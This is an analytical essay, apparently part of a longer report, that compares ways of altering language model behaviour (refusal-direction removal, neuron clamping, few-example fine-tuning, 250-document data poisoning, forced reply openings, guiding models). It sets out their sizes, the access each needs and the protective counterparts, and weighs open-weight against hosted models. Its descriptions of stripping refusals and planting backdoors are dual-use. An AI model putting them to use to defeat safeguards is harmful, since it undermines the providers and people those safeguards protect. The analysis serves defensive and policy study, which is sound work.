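A guiding model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Liu and colleagues' method uses two versions of the model, which together take up 28 gigabytes.

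Training data can be far smaller than the change it causes. Fine-tuning may adjust billions of weights, but the examples and the training procedure determine all the adjustments. At 17 bits per token, enough to pick one from a vocabulary of about 130,000, the single prompt that Microsoft used takes about 200 bits, not counting the information in the scores. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contain 420,000 tokens, or about 0.9 megabytes, although much of the text is gibberish that a short program could generate.

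Ranking the cases by count therefore gives a different order from ranking them by information. One neuron and one guiding model both count as one, but the model takes about three billion times as many bits to specify. The five tokens that open a harmful reply take about 85 bits, while the five learned tokens that protect against prompt injection consist of about 20,000 numbers and take 40 kilobytes. Thirty-eight tokens take less than a two-hundredth of the information in one direction.

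Neither ranking shows how strongly a change affects the model, because fixing one neuron at an extreme value damaged its general knowledge more than removing a whole direction did.

### Finding a change and applying it

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure task complexity by the length of the finished program, which leaves out the work of finding it. A short program can still be hard to find, just as a six-digit safe combination contains only about 20 bits but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations.

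Finding a refusal direction or a single neuron takes little compute. The 38 token swaps also take few bits to specify, but choosing them requires a fully trained model.

If S is the cost of the search and A the extra cost per answer, then n answers cost

S + nA.

Permanently changing a model's weights can take a noticeable amount of searching (S), but it adds almost no work per answer (A). Someone who downloads a ready-made guiding model does almost no searching but has to run the guide for every answer. Fei and colleagues timed two such methods on 100 maths problems. Nudging took 286 seconds and proxy tuning took 5,330, although they ran both without the caching that makes Nudging faster still. The added time hardly matters for a few answers, but it could decide which method is practical for a service with millions of users.

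Once someone shares an altered model, later users do not need to search for a neuron or direction. Specifying one of the 3,471 altered models that 10a Labs counted takes 12 bits. In practice, a misuser mostly has to find and run a suitable copy.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their measure could help judge whether to release a model's weights. The relevant quantity is

I = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ),

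the amount by which access to the model shortens the program for a dangerous task. If it is small, releasing the weights makes the task little easier. The idea is sound, but nobody has a good way to estimate the first term, which requires the shortest program that works without any pretrained model. A developer would also need to know how much of the help other public models already provide, and how hard it is to find the short program.

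### The cases side by side

| Case | What changes | Rough size | Access needed | How long it lasts | Protective counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token swaps | 38 tokens in a 1,000-token answer | 300 bits per answer | Choice of tokens, and a trained model to copy from | One answer | Steering an answer only where the model is uncertain |
| Opening of a reply | 5 tokens | 85 bits | Permission to start the reply | One answer | A fixed first word, recovery training, checks during the reply |
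| Single neuron | 1 activation | 37 bits | Activations or weights | As long as the rule is in place | Reading the neuron as an alarm |
| Refusal direction | 4,096 numbers | 8 kilobytes | Activations or weights | Permanently, if built into the weights | Selective steering, probes |
| Fine-tuning | 1 to 10 examples | Hundreds of bits to a few kilobytes | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Until further training reverses it | A refusal example at the end of training |
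| Poisoned documents | 250 documents | 0.9 megabytes | Web pages that a developer collects | Fades slowly during clean training | Filtering the data, scanning the model |
| Small guiding model | 7 billion parameters | 14 gigabytes | Token probabilities and choice of tokens | While the guide runs | A small trusted model as a guardrail |

An intervention's size is largely unrelated to the access it requires. The smallest intervention in the table requires control over the model's internals, while someone with a website could attempt the second largest. The access column is more useful than the size column for a provider deciding what to restrict.

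### One handle that turns both ways

Every harmful use in the table has a protective counterpart, often based on the same part of the model, so one could conclude that small interventions help both sides equally. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adds a direction to make a model refuse and subtracts the same direction to make it comply.

The symmetry between attackers and defenders does not hold in practical use. In that experiment, adding the direction counted as a success if the model refused harmless requests. This is a fair test of whether the direction controls refusal, but a provider would count those refusals as failures.

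Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Someone who removes refusals from all 1,000 changes the outcome of the harmful one and leaves almost unaffected the rest, which the model would have answered anyway. Adding refusals to all 1,000 would block 999 harmless requests, so a defender needs a detector to find the harmful one. Even a detector that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones will raise about ten false alarms for every harmful request it stops. Choosing a different direction doesn't solve this, since Joad and colleagues saw much the same trade-off with all 11 of their directions.

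Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in some other cases. In three of four comparisons, inserting tokens to improve maths answers took more changes than undoing the improvement. But undoing it meant changing a larger share of the answer in all four, so neither direction was consistently easier. Fine-tuning on a single prompt can remove a model's refusals, and fine-tuning on a single example can restore them. The method favours neither side much, and the advantage goes to whoever controls the model afterwards.

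### Who acts last on downloaded weights

Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what. With an open-weight model, an attacker can study a safeguard unobserved for as long as necessary, then remove it without any response from the developer.

The attacker also needs only one method that works. If ten independent methods each have a 10% chance of defeating a safeguard, at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. Real methods are not independent, and a safeguard that stops one may stop several similar ones. But the developer has to anticipate every method before release, including those nobody has invented yet.

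A successful method then spreads through copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published altered models and 1,011 that had repackaged them, with fairly little overlap between the two groups. There were about 640 publishers before the automatic tool appeared. The second-largest repackager, which had made 11% of the copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Checking how many of its 936 copies are still available elsewhere would test how durable the supply is.

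This argument is convincing for refusals but weaker for dangerous abilities, which a developer can still limit by filtering the training data or by not releasing the most capable models. An attacker who acts last can't draw out knowledge the model lacks, but does have time to add some.

Whoever acts last is also usually not an attacker. A company that builds a service on a downloaded model can add its own safeguards, which its users can't remove.

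In data poisoning, the attacker acts first, because they have to publish the poisoned documents before training begins. Acting last helps the defender, but they can train a backdoor away quickly only if they know which behaviour to target.

### What only the provider can reach

Normally only the provider of a hosted model can read its activations. An attacker can't remove a direction or hold a neuron at a fixed value in a model on Anthropic's servers, so the easiest attacks on open-weight models can't be used there.

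Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest, however, that access to activations mainly reduces the computation needed for protection. Their exchange classifier, which needs only the text, had already cut the rate of serious flaws by more than half. Red-teamers found four attacks that made the older system answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack on the new classifier, after 100 hours. The counts from after the activation probe was added are too small to show whether it lowered the rate further.

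Keeping the weights secret gives the provider a second advantage, because outsiders can't run the automatic searches that made probes and learned tokens less effective in tests with full access. They have to send requests and observe the replies, and the provider can notice repeated attempts and block the account. This makes attacks considerably harder but doesn't prevent all of them. Both advantages depend on the provider using them and on nobody stealing the weights.

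### Fine-tuning services, where both sides have some control

A fine-tuning service falls between the other two cases. An attacker can make a lasting change without seeing the weights, but the provider can inspect or reverse the change before anyone uses the model.

Zhang and colleagues, who restored refusals with one example, tested what happens when a customer hides harmful data in a legitimate training job. They mixed 100 harmful examples into data that teaches a model to write database queries. Llama 3 8B then answered 97% of harmful requests. After training on the refusal example, it answered none, and its score on the database task fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%. The repair still worked on this model when they reworded the harmful data in two ways.

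The repair also takes little enough computing time to apply to every job. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it took about 0.02 hours, compared with 2.45 hours for the only other tested method that eliminated harmful answers. On GPT-4.1 it took about 0.01 hours.

A provider still has to check the result. Microsoft recommends testing safety alongside ordinary abilities whenever a team adapts a model. Those tests would catch a model that has stopped refusing, but they could miss a backdoor. A customer can also plant a backdoor through the provider's service, and a refusal example doesn't always remove it.

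The provider can also withdraw the service, as OpenAI is doing. That removes this route for attackers, but it also gives a hospital or company that needs a specially trained model more reason to choose an open-weight one, where no provider can check the result.
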